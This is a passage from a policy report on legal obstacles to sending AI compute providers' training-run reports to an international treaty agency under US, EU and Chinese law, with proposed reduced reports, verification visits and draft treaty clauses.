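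| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 US persons | None | None |
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons | None | None |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 US persons | None | None |

The 400 reports are well below the thresholds even if all 2,000 people in them are Americans. In a typical report, only the engineer has login records and only the billing contact might have a card in her own name, so the reports would contain data that counts toward the thresholds on at most about 800 people. A single provider would have to file about 10,000 reports a year to reach either of the first two thresholds.

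If a dataset mixes categories, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The address field could cause trouble because it includes the place a company's training request came from. The Department of Justice does not treat an IP address as precise geolocation, but a street address for the machine that sent the request might qualify. The limit for the whole dataset would then fall to 1,000, uncomfortably close to 800. Naming only the city would avoid the problem.

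If the full register includes logins or payment details, it is bulk data on almost any realistic assumption. If it were split among 25 American providers with 80,000 accounts each, every provider would be below the threshold for login records alone. But if one in eight of each provider's accounts included an individual's card number, each provider would reach the 10,000-person threshold for financial data.

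The rule covers two kinds of "government-related data" in any amount: precise location data for places on a list of sensitive government sites, and sensitive personal data that a party markets as being about current or recent government staff. A single report that located a training request inside a listed military base could therefore fall under the rule.

### A filing that nobody pays for

Part 202 regulates four types of transaction: data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements. A provider that files a report isn't hiring the agency, buying services from it or selling it shares. That leaves data brokerage, which means selling data, licensing access to it or entering into a "similar commercial transaction", where the recipient did not collect the data from the people concerned.

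The Department of Justice illustrated the limits of this definition with two examples. A researcher who shares Americans' genetic data without payment with a colleague in a country of concern, while they write a paper together, is not engaged in data brokerage, but one who accepts a grant from a university in such a country on condition that he shares the data is. The Department's later guidance confirms that a covered transaction needs "some payment or other valuable consideration". A provider that files a report because the law requires it, and receives nothing in return, does not seem to be selling anything.

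The rule's exemptions cast some doubt on this. One lets drug companies submit coded patient data to Chinese regulators, and another covers banks that answer requests from financial regulators in countries of concern. If an unpaid filing with a regulator were never a covered transaction, neither drug companies nor banks would need these exemptions for it. The Department also wrote that the drug exemption would generally not cover identifiable bulk data, even when a foreign regulator saw them during an inspection, which suggests it thought the rule could cover inspections.

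The most likely explanation is that a drug company gets something valuable for its filing, namely permission to sell the drug. The Department may also have wanted to reassure companies about filings that the rule did not cover anyway. If the first explanation is right, a bare duty to report would still be outside the rule, but a licensing scheme would be less clearly so. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and a regulator could argue that this approval is given in exchange for the data. That argument would be easier still to make if the agency reimbursed providers for preparing their reports.

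### Chinese officials on the agency's staff

If the filing did count as a transaction, the provider would next have to check whether it gives a covered person access to the data. A foreign organisation is a covered person if countries of concern or other covered persons own at least half of it, if it exists under the law of a country of concern, or if it has its principal place of business there. A treaty agency has no shareholders and exists under international law, so it would meet one of these tests only if its headquarters were in a country of concern, for example in Shanghai rather than Vienna. The Attorney General can also designate an organisation that takes direction from a country of concern, but it would be weak grounds for designation that such countries held two of the fifteen seats on the agency's executive council.

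Individual staff can be covered persons. A Chinese official on loan to the agency who remains her ministry's employee is covered even if she lives in Vienna, because the rule covers foreign employees of the government of a country of concern wherever they are. A Chinese citizen who lives in Vienna and works only for the agency is not covered unless the Attorney General designates him.

The provider would not normally have to investigate this, because the Department of Justice does not generally expect companies to check whom their foreign counterparts employ, provided nobody is trying to evade the rule. In one of the final rule's examples, an American genetics company stores its database with a foreign cloud company that hires people living in countries of concern to manage it, and the storage contract remains lawful. A provider could argue that sending data to the agency is lawful for the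 same reason. However, a similar example assumes that the American company did not know about the covered employee, and the provider would know that the agency's council had Chinese and Russian members.

According to the guidance, the rule also applies when a covered person signs a deal for an organisation that is not itself a covered person. A Chinese secondee should therefore not sign an agreement under which the provider supplies bulk data.

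Unless the Attorney General has designated her, the Chinese official counts as a US person only while she is in the United States, so reading the file on a terminal in Texas would not by itself be a covered transaction. But the rule also bans transactions whose purpose is evasion, and one of its examples is a data broker who invites a buyer from China to collect the data in the United States. An inspection under a published treaty looks much less like evasion, though a provider that arranged visits solely to get around the rule would risk violating that ban.

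Americans who work for the agency face a separate risk. A US person may not knowingly direct a foreign organisation to do something that would break the rule if a US person did it. For example, an American running the agency's data division might hire a Chinese official to work on a bulk register of American customers. If she did so without the security measures the rule requires for such jobs, she could break the law even though the agency had not.

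### Passing reports on and storing them

Part 202 also requires an American seller of bulk data to get a contractual promise from any foreign buyer who is not a covered person that the buyer will not resell or license the data to a country of concern or covered person. If the seller learns of or suspects a breach of that promise, it has 14 days to report it to the Justice Department.

An unpaid filing would not trigger this condition. If the filing did count as brokerage, the agency would have to sign the promise. The rule bans only further data brokerage, so the agency could still give reports to China for free. The guidance describes a broader promise not to "resell or give access", but says the regulations prevail if the two differ. A cautious provider would ask for the broader promise, and an agency with a duty to inform its Chinese member could not make that promise.

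The rule is most likely to affect an ordinary provider through data storage. If the Texas company paid a Chinese-owned hosting firm in Singapore to store a bulk register, that would be a restricted transaction, allowed only if the company followed security requirements from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Anderson and colleagues add that the company would need a written compliance programme and an annual independent audit, and would have to keep records for at least ten years. The rule would still apply if the data were encrypted, although encryption could help meet the security requirements.

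If the agency hired the same firm, the contract would be between two foreign parties and Part 202 would not normally apply. The American provider would have complied with the law, yet a Chinese-owned company would have Americans' login records on its servers. The founders would have to prevent this through the agency's own purchasing rules.

### Exemptions for government business and international agreements

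A filing that meets every test may still be lawful, because Part 202 is not meant to stop the US government from sharing data with other countries. Section 202.504 exempts the government's official business and any authorised activity of a federal department. If the Texas provider filed with the Commerce Department and Commerce forwarded the report to the agency, this exemption would cover the forwarding. The provider's own filing would be a domestic transfer, which the rule does not regulate.

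The same section exempts transactions under a grant, contract or other agreement with the US government. In one of the final rule's examples, a federal grant directs a research institute to publish genetic data in a database that users in countries of concern can pay to access, and the publication is exempt. A provider that had agreed with Commerce to send its reports straight to the international agency could also rely on this exemption, but it would not cover anything the provider chose to send beyond the terms of the agreement.

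Section 202.507 is more useful for a treaty. It exempts transfers that federal law requires or permits, and those made under an international agreement "to which the United States is a party". It names 15 agreements.

| Subject | Agreements that the section names |
|---|---|
| Health | The WHO Constitution, the International Health Regulations and a 2013 medical science protocol with China |
| Crime | Mutual legal assistance with China, Russia and Venezuela; an extradition treaty with Cuba from 1905 |
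| Customs | Agreements with China and Russia |
| Tax | A treaty with China and an agreement with Macau on American account holders |
| Science | The 1979 science and technology agreement with China |
| Transport and post | Conventions on civil aviation and maritime traffic, and an agreement on postal payments |

Five of the 15 are with mainland China, so the US government evidently accepted that American data would sometimes have to go there. The World Health Organization (WHO), which includes China, is the closest parallel to the agency. The three listed articles of its constitution oblige members to send it health laws, statistics, disease reports and further information on request. An AI treaty might not have to list every field of a report to qualify. But health statistics rarely name anyone, so the WHO entry is weak evidence that a treaty could cover names and logins. The crime agreements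 are better evidence because officials use them to exchange details about particular people, though case by case.

The list begins with "including", so a new treaty would qualify without an amendment to the rule. One commenter feared that companies would exploit this by citing trade agreements that make general promises of free data flow, and the Department of Justice agreed in the final rule that they should not. The exemption does not cover the World Trade Organization's services agreement, other trade agreements, or arrangements that "merely facilitate international commercial data flows". The AI treaty should therefore state that providers or governments must send training-run reports to the agency, because a promise by members to let data move freely would not be enough.

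A political declaration might not be enough either. The section deals separately with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members adopted as a non-binding arrangement. This suggests the Department did not think "international agreement" clearly covered it. But the agreement would not have to be a formal treaty, because several of the listed ones never went to the Senate.

One commenter asked the Department to extend the exemption to transfers that "facilitate or otherwise relate to" legal compliance, noting that some financial institutions do more than the law requires. The Department declined. A transfer is exempt only if federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it, or if it is an ordinary part of complying with federal law. If the treaty called for the name of each customer's ultimate owner, a provider that also sent the names of the whole finance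 department could not rely on the treaty to exempt the extra names.

The exemption covers only agreements "to which the United States is a party", so it ends when the country leaves an agreement, even if the rule still lists it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, which takes a year's notice. If the United States left an AI treaty in the same way, providers would lose the exemption on the day the withdrawal took effect.

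Without membership, the Justice Department could still permit the filings by licence. A general licence covers a class of transactions without requiring individual applications, and the Department can revoke it at any time. Part 202 has no standing licence for international organisations, but one could be modelled on those used in US sanctions programmes. A Treasury rule in the Federal Register refers to sanctions licences that authorise the official business of certain international organisations.

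The Department of Justice seems not to have amended Part 202 in 2026. Well into the year, its web page for the programme, *Data Security*, listed only one amendment, which corrected a cross-reference in April 2025. In July, the government's online copy of the rule, eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, still had definitions for Cuba and Venezuela, and in August Anderson and colleagues described the same six countries of concern.

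### Message content and customer records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 could cause more trouble for reports that go through the US government. It limits what companies that offer communications or computing services to the public may disclose about their customers. The act would normally cover a cloud company that rents out chips to anyone with a credit card, but a company that builds one cluster for one customer could argue that it does not serve the public.

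The Act protects the content of communications most strongly. A provider may not give it to anyone, with limited exceptions such as the customer's consent. Content includes files that a customer uploads, and the Act also mentions material that the provider's computers create by processing what the customer sent. A trained model's weights could well fit that description, though courts do not seem to have considered the question. The sample report contains no weights or training data, so this protection would matter mainly if the agency later asked to inspect the model.

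A provider may, however, disclose customer records, such as names, payment details and login times, to anyone other than a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. That definition does not cover an international agency or a foreign government. So the Texas provider could send the report to Vienna without breaching this Act, but it would need a specific legal ground to send the same report to the Commerce Department.

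The grounds include a court order, certain subpoenas and the customer's consent. Federal officials can use an administrative subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, session times, temporary network addresses and means of payment. This is close to the list the Bureau proposed in 2024. But a subpoena normally concerns particular customers, and a standing duty to report every large run doesn't clearly fit any of the grounds. This is awkward for the treaty's designers, because filing through a national authority is the safest route in both Europe and China.

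Congress could solve the problem with a sentence in the law that created the reporting duty. Providers could also write consent into their contracts. The customer company would have to give that consent as the subscriber, so the provider would not need to ask each engineer. Sending the report to the agency and having the agency return it to Washington might comply with the letter of the Act, but a judge could easily see this as a way around the protection.

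The bulk data rule, Part 202, gives individuals no right to sue, but plaintiffs now use the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act, to enforce it indirectly. In several recent cases, they have argued that a company unlawfully intercepted their communications in order to send data to firms linked to countries of concern. Anderson and colleagues report that an Illinois federal court let one such case, *Baker v. Index Exchange*, proceed in June 2026. This argument doesn't fit a provider's account records well, because the provider usually creates them by running its own service and intercepts nothing. The legal risk would be greater if the provider monitored a customer's traffic to fill in the report.

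### The 2024 Act on data brokers

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, or making it available, to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to entities those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act sets no minimum amount of data, so in principle providing a single person's bank account number could violate it.

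The Department of Justice, comparing the Act with its own rule, notes that the Act applies only to third-party data brokers. A cloud company that reports on its own customers is unlikely to be one. This is less certain for data about owners and engineers, because their details usually come from their company rather than from them. But the Act defines a broker as someone who provides data for valuable consideration, so it does not cover an unpaid filing, for much the same reason that Part 202 probably does not.

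If the agency did pay for data, the Act could be harder to satisfy than Part 202 because it has no exemption for international agreements. The provider would have to argue that the agency was not under Chinese or Russian control. That seems right for an organisation with members from all over the world, but it would be better not to depend on that argument.

### Technical information and inspection equipment

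For a corporate customer, none of these privacy rules cover the fields about machines, but export controls still can. The Export Administration Regulations define "technology" as information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing, installing or operating an item. The sample report gives the chip model and an estimate of the run's size, neither of which would help anyone build or operate the chip. A detailed answer in the security field might help someone do so if it explained how to configure a cluster of controlled chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access concerns who may use advanced chips from abroad, so it does not determine whether a report about them may leave the country.

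These controls would still apply if inspectors read the file in Texas, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Chinese official who temporarily became a US person under Part 202 would still count as a Chinese national under these controls, so the provider might need a licence before showing her a configuration guide.

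US export law already exempts some exports for international inspections from licensing. BIS's *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as permission to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. The exception for official bodies, in section 740.11 of title 15, covers international nuclear safeguards and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, among other things, according to eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

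An older version of the exception appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, and international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It lets exporters send "commodities or software" to two named recipients, the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart Euratom, for official safeguards use. An American manufacturer could therefore ship a measuring instrument to the atomic energy agency's headquarters in Vienna without applying for a licence each time.

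The Commerce Department could add the AI agency to this section by regulation. This would help most with equipment, for instance if inspectors wanted to install American monitoring devices in a Chinese data centre. The nuclear wording would not be enough for reports, because it covers goods and software but not technology. The department would also have to include technical information in the new paragraph and specify whether the agency could show it to staff from countries that could not receive it directly.

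## Changing the report so that fewer restrictions apply

Most of the legal difficulty comes from fields about people, plus a few about security at large sites. An agency would seldom need most of these fields. If governments redesign the report before they negotiate, the treaty will have to deal with fewer laws, but the agency will find it harder to catch a developer who cheats.

### What providers can report without opening a customer's files

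Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the job uses. Billing records give an upper limit on the number of operations, and power use and network traffic help to distinguish training from other work, so the provider doesn't need to read the customer's code or data.

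A dishonest customer can fake much of the information that identifies it, such as a billing address or an IP address, but can hardly alter the record of the machines it rented. The figures about machines are therefore more reliable than the fields about people, and they also raise fewer privacy problems.

Heim and colleagues were more cautious about recognising training. Earlier software had reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but mostly on jobs that researchers had run themselves. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

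Rahman and Tajdari have since tested the idea on 1,404 runs in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Their software used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw and temperature, and distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the jobs that were not training, so a provider with 10,000 such jobs would get about 306 false alarms. Checking only large jobs would reduce that number. Accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds the software had not seen before.

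The largest tests used eight chips, whereas a month-long run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 780 H100s. The method also works only if nobody has tampered with the readings. That is a fair assumption when a customer rents someone else's machines, but not when the provider or its government is cheating. For now, a provider can report a job's size more confidently than its purpose.

### The reduced report

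The reduced version keeps the information that shows who is training, where and on what scale.

| Field in the full report | Reduced version | What the agency loses |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Company name or a fixed code; always a code for an individual | With a code, immediate recognition of a customer it already suspects |
| Owners | A code for the ultimate parent company | Links between companies that share only a human owner |
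| Address | Countries of the customer's headquarters and the data centre | The location of the site it may need to inspect |
| Payment | None | Signs that two customers pay from the same account |
| Contact | None | Someone to ask about an odd figure |
| Access records | None | Clues to who runs the account and whether clusters are linked |
| Size of the run | A band, such as 5 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations | Exact totals |
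| Dates | The quarter of the run | Proof that two runs overlapped |
| Training practices | Accelerator class, meaning a performance range instead of a model name | Help in tracing smuggled chips |
| Security practices | None | Warning that someone could steal the weights |
| Security incidents | None | Warning that someone may already have stolen them |

The report on customer 0417 would shrink to one line: a German company did a training run in Germany in the first quarter, on H100-class chips, using between 5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. The 400 full reports name 2,000 people. If eight of the customers were individuals or one-person firms, the reduced reports would concern about eight people, each identified by a code.

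Under EU law, a reduced report on an ordinary company would contain no personal data, so the GDPR would not require a ground for transferring it. The provider would still have to consider trade-secrets law and Article 32 of the Data Act, but a competitor would learn much less from a band of values and a calendar quarter than from an exact figure and a start date. Replacing a large company's name with a code changes nothing under the GDPR, but it helps with commercial secrecy and with China's limits on exporting lists of sensitive customers.

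The coarser figures also help in China because they make it harder to estimate a site's capacity. The band and quarter reported for customer 0417 could describe about 130 H100s running at half capacity for the whole quarter, or more than 3,300 running for a week. However, a ministry could treat a year's reports together as important data, and the ban on giving data to foreign authorities without approval would still apply to the reduced report.

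In the United States, a reduced report on a company would avoid the bulk data rule and export controls. The Stored Communications Act would still restrict what the Texas provider could file with the Commerce Department, because the Act also protects companies' records.

The US Constitution also gives a reason to ask American providers only for figures. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the government can probably require providers to report objective measures, such as processing power and training time, because courts give routine business records little protection against searches. A duty to decrypt files would be much more vulnerable to challenge, and a duty to judge whether a customer's model was dangerous might be too.

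Even an exact number of operations is a crude measure of what a model can do, and a band is cruder. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth of the computing used in GPT-4o's original training, yet o1 did substantially better on science and mathematics tests. A company that gave an existing model this kind of extra training might appear only in a low band.

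### A training run split among three providers

Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires cloud providers to report only runs above that figure. A developer wants to perform a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It rents about 470 H100s for a month from each of three providers, in Ireland, Malaysia and Texas, and performs 6 × 10²³ operations at each. Each part is below the threshold, so no provider files a report and the agency can't calculate the total.

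Reporting therefore has to start well below the limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) suggests tracking jobs from 10²⁴ operations if the legal limit is 10²⁶. The same ratio here would put the reporting threshold at 10²², and all three providers would have to file. To stay below it, the developer would need to split the run into more than 180 pieces and keep any provider from noticing that several pieces belonged together.

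The agency would then receive three reports, each showing a permitted run of between 5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. If each country used its own code for the customer, they would look like reports on three unrelated companies. Trying every combination would not help much, because 100 reports in a quarter can form 161,700 different groups of three. If the reports shared a code, the agency could add them up and get a total between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit even at the low end.

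This works only if the bands are fairly narrow. If one band covered everything from 10²³ to 10²⁴, the same reports would add up to between 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴, and the agency could not tell whether the developer had broken the treaty. Bands starting at 1, 2 and 5 times each power of ten are a reasonable compromise, though some cases would still be unclear. For example, three runs in the band from 2 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²³ could total between 6 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁴, so the agency would have to ask for exact figures.

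The harder problem is giving the customer the same code in all three countries. If the three customers are subsidiaries of one company, the authorities can use a code for the parent company, and that code is company data. But a developer trying to avoid detection could use three companies connected only by the woman who owns them. To link the reports, the authorities would need a code for her, and a code for a person is normally still personal data for the authority that assigned it.

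PPC Land reports that the EDPB's 2025 guidelines on coded data distinguish between codes that stay the same for each person, codes that vary by context and codes that change with every transaction. The agency could add up an owner's runs only if her code stayed the same. But a permanent code would let it build a record on her, and the longer the record, the easier it would be to guess who she was. If the agency could also ask for her name, the code would probably still be personal data in its hands, even under *EDPS v SRB*.

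Adding one owner's code to each report would make the GDPR apply again to data about up to 400 people, but it seems worth doing because otherwise anyone with three shell companies could defeat the system. The code would not reveal a developer who paid other people to pose as the owners, but neither would the full report unless the provider or the authority properly checked the names.

Leaving out IP addresses would also remove evidence that could help detect a training run split among providers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain that newer methods can cut communication between sites by as much as a factor of 500, which makes it easier to split a run this way. Data volumes and the IP addresses that a cluster communicates with might reveal that the parts are connected, but Kryś and colleagues think this will be hard unless providers share information.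 A provider could check the traffic itself and report only whether the cluster exchanged large amounts of data with outside computers. Seferis and Fist would treat such an exchange as suspicious, since training doesn't normally require it.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers pool information to identify customers who divide their purchases. Seferis and Fist think that detection is probably feasible and that the main obstacle is getting the United States, the EU and China to agree on a procedure. But they assume that fewer than ten providers can support the largest runs. With a threshold of 10²², the agency would rely on many more companies, some of them bad at checking their customers.

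Others doubt that governments can control computing this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's view that such control would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. If he is right, sending the agency fuller reports would not solve the problem either.

### Comparing three designs

Governments could send full reports abroad, send reduced reports and keep the names in the country, or let the agency's staff read full files there. The table covers the case where reports sent abroad go through the national authority and reduced reports include owners' codes.

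| | Full reports sent abroad | Reduced reports sent abroad, names released on justified request | Full files read inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | A legal basis for disclosure and a ground for transfer for everyone named | The same for owners' codes, individual customers and released names; confidentiality rules for company fields | The same as for full reports sent abroad |
| Chinese law | A security assessment for personal information that the authority exports and for any important data | The same for codes and released names, and for company fields if a ministry designates them | Official approval to show the file, and the export rules for notes that staff take home |
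| US law | A ground under the Stored Communications Act for filing with Commerce; an export-control check of the security fields | A ground under the same act for filing with Commerce | An export-control check before foreign staff see technical details |
| Main cost to the agency | Delay or refusal while governments clear the personal and security fields | Dependence on governments for names | Difficulty comparing files from different countries |

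With reduced reports, most names would never leave the country. If the agency asked for names in ten cases a year and received two each time, Germany would send details of 20 people instead of 2,000. Each release would still be a transfer, but Germany could give a specific reason for it. Occasional releases also fit the GDPR's public-interest exception much better than routine ones.

The authority would have to keep the list of names from anyone meant to see only codes. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* describes this separation as one of the steps that make coding effective. For example, a German delegate to the agency's council who read coded reports should have no access to the German list.

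Protecting privacy this way would make the agency less independent. A government could delay its answer or refuse, unless the treaty required it to release the name. By asking for the name, the agency would also reveal to the national authority whom it suspected. If the government was behind the secret training run, it would then have time to move the chips or prepare an explanation.

In the EU, letting the agency's inspectors read files inside the country would probably still be a transfer. According to JD Supra, the EDPB's guidelines list creating an account and granting access rights among the ways to make data available, and a literal reading could cover access that nobody has used yet. The Frankfurt provider might therefore make a transfer on the day it set up an inspector's login.

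The Beijing provider would still need official approval, although China has accepted inspections on limited terms before, as in Hong Kong. The Texas provider might still need an export licence before showing a foreign inspector technical details. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) discusses the Remote Access Security Act, a US bill that would extend the definition of exports to include remote access to computing power. The bill targets customers who use chips remotely from abroad, so it should not affect an inspector who only reads records.

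The bigger weakness of in-country reading is that it can miss a run split between countries. Inspectors in Dublin and Kuala Lumpur might read the same owner's name, but if neither could take it out of the country, nobody would notice the match. To find it, they would have to leave with a shared code for the owner, and the agency would then receive much of the reduced report anyway.

Visits are better for checking whether a report is true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical access can often replace technical checks that are not ready yet. For example, inspectors could count the chips at a site and compare its capacity with the runs it had reported. A site with 1,000 H100s at half capacity could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in a 90-day quarter. If its reports and other records accounted for only 10²⁴,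 the inspectors could ask, without learning any customer's name, what the remaining chips had been doing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it checks nuclear plants' itemised inventories of material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests confidential hardware inventories for data centres, but rates their feasibility as low for now because they need a central body with the power to demand them. An inventory of a large Chinese site could also count as "important data" under Chinese law, which is a good reason to read it on site rather than send it abroad.

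The most practical arrangement is probably to send reduced reports routinely and use visits to count chips and examine suspicious cases. If one report in 20 led to a visit, the agency would make 20 visits a year for the 400 reports, plus some to sites that had reported nothing. A much lower reporting threshold would produce many more reports, and the agency would have to choose its visits more carefully or hire many more inspectors.

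## Writing treaty clauses that permit the transfer

Even the reduced report contains some data that the law restricts, such as codes for owners, and the agency would sometimes also need a name. A treaty would have to permit those transfers in terms that a German privacy regulator, a Chinese ministry and an American court could all accept. The indented clauses are illustrations written for this report, and no government has negotiated them. They assume that national authorities forward the reports and release names only on a justified request, and that Germany, China and the United States all join the treaty.

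### Two models from cybercrime treaties

Diplomats have recently faced the same problem in two treaties on cybercrime, and they resolved it in opposite ways.

The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, helps police and prosecutors obtain electronic evidence from other countries. Its Article 14, printed in the UK Government's *Second Additional Protocol Cybercrime* (2022), contains detailed privacy rules. Each government must accept that data handled under those rules satisfy its own law on international transfers, and may not require further authorisation. It can attach conditions to a particular transfer, but not "generic data protection conditions". It can suspend transfers on privacy grounds only if it has substantial evidence that the other side has seriously broken the rules or is about to. It must normally give notice and consult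 first. Two governments can agree to use different privacy terms.

Under Article 36 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text negotiators agreed in 2024, a country does not have to transfer personal data if doing so would break its own data-protection law. It may try to make the transfer lawful by imposing conditions.

The agency's founders should start from Article 14 of the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention rather than from the UN convention. Under the UN wording, the German and Chinese authorities would face the same transfer rules as they do today, and a government could excuse itself from reporting by passing a stricter privacy law. But Article 14 would need rewriting, because it relies on each country's own courts, regulators and retention rules, and the agency would have none of these. China would also be harder to persuade, because it has signed the UN convention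 but is not a party to the Budapest Convention, and only parties can join the protocol. The United States has signed the protocol but not the UN convention.

Neither treaty is in force. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories and four ratifications, one short of the five needed for entry into force. eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists Serbia and Japan as having ratified in 2023, and Hungary and Costa Rica followed in 2026. If a fifth country ratified on 10 December 2026, the protocol would take effect on 1 April 2027, almost five years after it opened for signature.

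The UN convention has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. UNODC notes that it stays open for signature until 31 December 2026. Governments have not settled how its future conference will work, and at a January 2026 session they failed to agree on the role of civil-society groups, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. So no one yet has practical experience of how either privacy article would work.

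### Requiring the reports

> Clause 1. To protect public security by detecting training runs above 10²⁴ operations, each Party shall require compute providers in its territory to report every run above 10²² operations.

European law requires a specific public-interest purpose, and this clause states one that a court could test. The International Health Regulations work similarly. They require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency, and they allow personal data to be used where essential to manage a health risk.

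The clause binds governments, so the Frankfurt provider would normally still need a German or EU law requiring it to file. A fixed reporting threshold would become outdated as developers learned to train better models with less computing. In the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the agency's head could therefore change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the executive council's approval. But if the head lowered the reporting threshold tenfold, many more people would appear in reports before any parliament had considered the change. A safer rule would apply the new threshold immediately to company data, and to data about people only after countries had updated their laws.

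> Clause 2. Each Party shall designate a national authority, which shall check each report and send it to the Agency within ten days. A provider need not report directly to the Agency unless its government instructs it to.

This clause lets Germany use the GDPR's route for agreements between public bodies, and it means the Beijing provider does not have to give data to a foreign body. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires each member to have a national authority. In the United States, an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code gave that role to the State Department and had the Commerce Department write many of the rules for industry.

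The deadline is short because the Second Protocol's timetable would be too slow. A government that receives an order under the protocol has up to 45 days to serve it on a service provider, which then has up to 20 days to produce a subscriber's details. A month-long training run could finish well within those 65 days.

A government could still alter a report before forwarding it. To make this detectable, the provider could send the agency a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. The string would reveal nothing readable if the provider mixed a random number into it. A Chinese regulator might still object that the provider had given something to a foreign body. The fingerprint would also be useless if the government had told the provider what to write.

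### Making the transfer lawful at home

> Clause 3. Before ratifying, each Party shall bring into force the laws listed for it in Annex B and certify that its providers and national authority may lawfully send the reports.

Annex B would list a reporting statute for Germany, a special export procedure for China, and an exception to the Stored Communications Act for the United States. That act restricts what providers can tell the government about their customers. Most treaties require less. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to adopt the necessary measures through their own constitutional processes, but they can join before they finish. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the president named a national authority in June 1999.

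Requiring the laws first would avoid such a gap but delay the start. A later legislature could still repeal them, so the treaty should also require each government to tell the others about any relevant change, preferably before it takes effect.

> Clause 4. Each Party recognises the Agency as an approved recipient. A report that complies with this Agreement needs no further authorisation under the Party's data-protection, data-security or data-export law. Where that law requires official approval before anyone gives data to a foreign or international body, ratification constitutes that approval.

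The second sentence follows Article 14 of the Second Protocol, and the third gives standing approval under China's two bans on giving data to foreign authorities. Without that approval, the Beijing provider or its national authority might have to seek permission for each report.

In the EU, this wording would achieve little by itself. As the Canadian passenger-data case showed, the Court examines how well a treaty protects people in practice, so the clause would depend on the safeguards later in the text. In China, the difficulty is important data, which must pass a security assessment. A ministry could designate a field as important after ratification and argue that the standing approval never covered it. The founders could add the words "including data that a Party later designates as important", but Beijing would probably resist giving up that power. As a more realistic compromise, Chinese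 regulators could assess all the fields once before the treaty took effect, then renew the approval every three years.

> Clause 5. This Agreement requires national authorities to transfer the data in Annex A to the Agency, and authorises providers to do so where a Party instructs them to file directly. This applies whatever the nationality of the Agency's staff.

The American bulk data rule exempts transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises, so the clause uses the verbs "require" and "authorise". It does not use "facilitate" or "encourage", because those words would make it look more like a trade agreement's general promise to let data flow. The clause's last sentence addresses the objection that a Chinese employee of the agency might see the data.

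US chemical weapons law uses equally direct language. Under the US Code, confidential business information "shall be disclosed" to the treaty body's secretariat or to other member states as the convention provides. Under the implementing regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the government "will disclose or otherwise provide" it. An official who wanted to withhold a company's declaration would need grounds in the convention or another law.

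The exemption would still end if the United States left the treaty. The clause also might not override the Stored Communications Act, so Annex B calls for Congress to amend that Act.

> Clause 6. A Party shall not rely on its domestic law to withhold a report, except under Clause 13. If another agreement between the Parties restricts the transfer, this Agreement prevails.

The first sentence restates the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that a country's own law does not excuse it from performing a treaty. The second resembles Article 103 of the UN Charter, which puts members' Charter obligations above their obligations under other agreements.

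These rules operate between governments, and a national court may still apply its own law. The EU adopted a regulation freezing a Saudi businessman's assets to carry out UN Security Council sanctions. In *Kadi* (2008), the CJEU annulled the regulation as it applied to him because he had had no fair chance to defend himself. An American court would apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty. China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law requires the state to implement its treaties, but implementation must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. The clause would let other governments complain about a missing report, but the Frankfurt provider could not use it to defend itself against a privacy claim under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

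### Limiting what the agency receives and keeps

> Clause 7. A report shall contain only the fields in Annex A and no free text. It shall identify individual customers and ultimate owners only by a code. Two-thirds of the Parties may add a field about companies, but adding a field about people requires every Party's consent.

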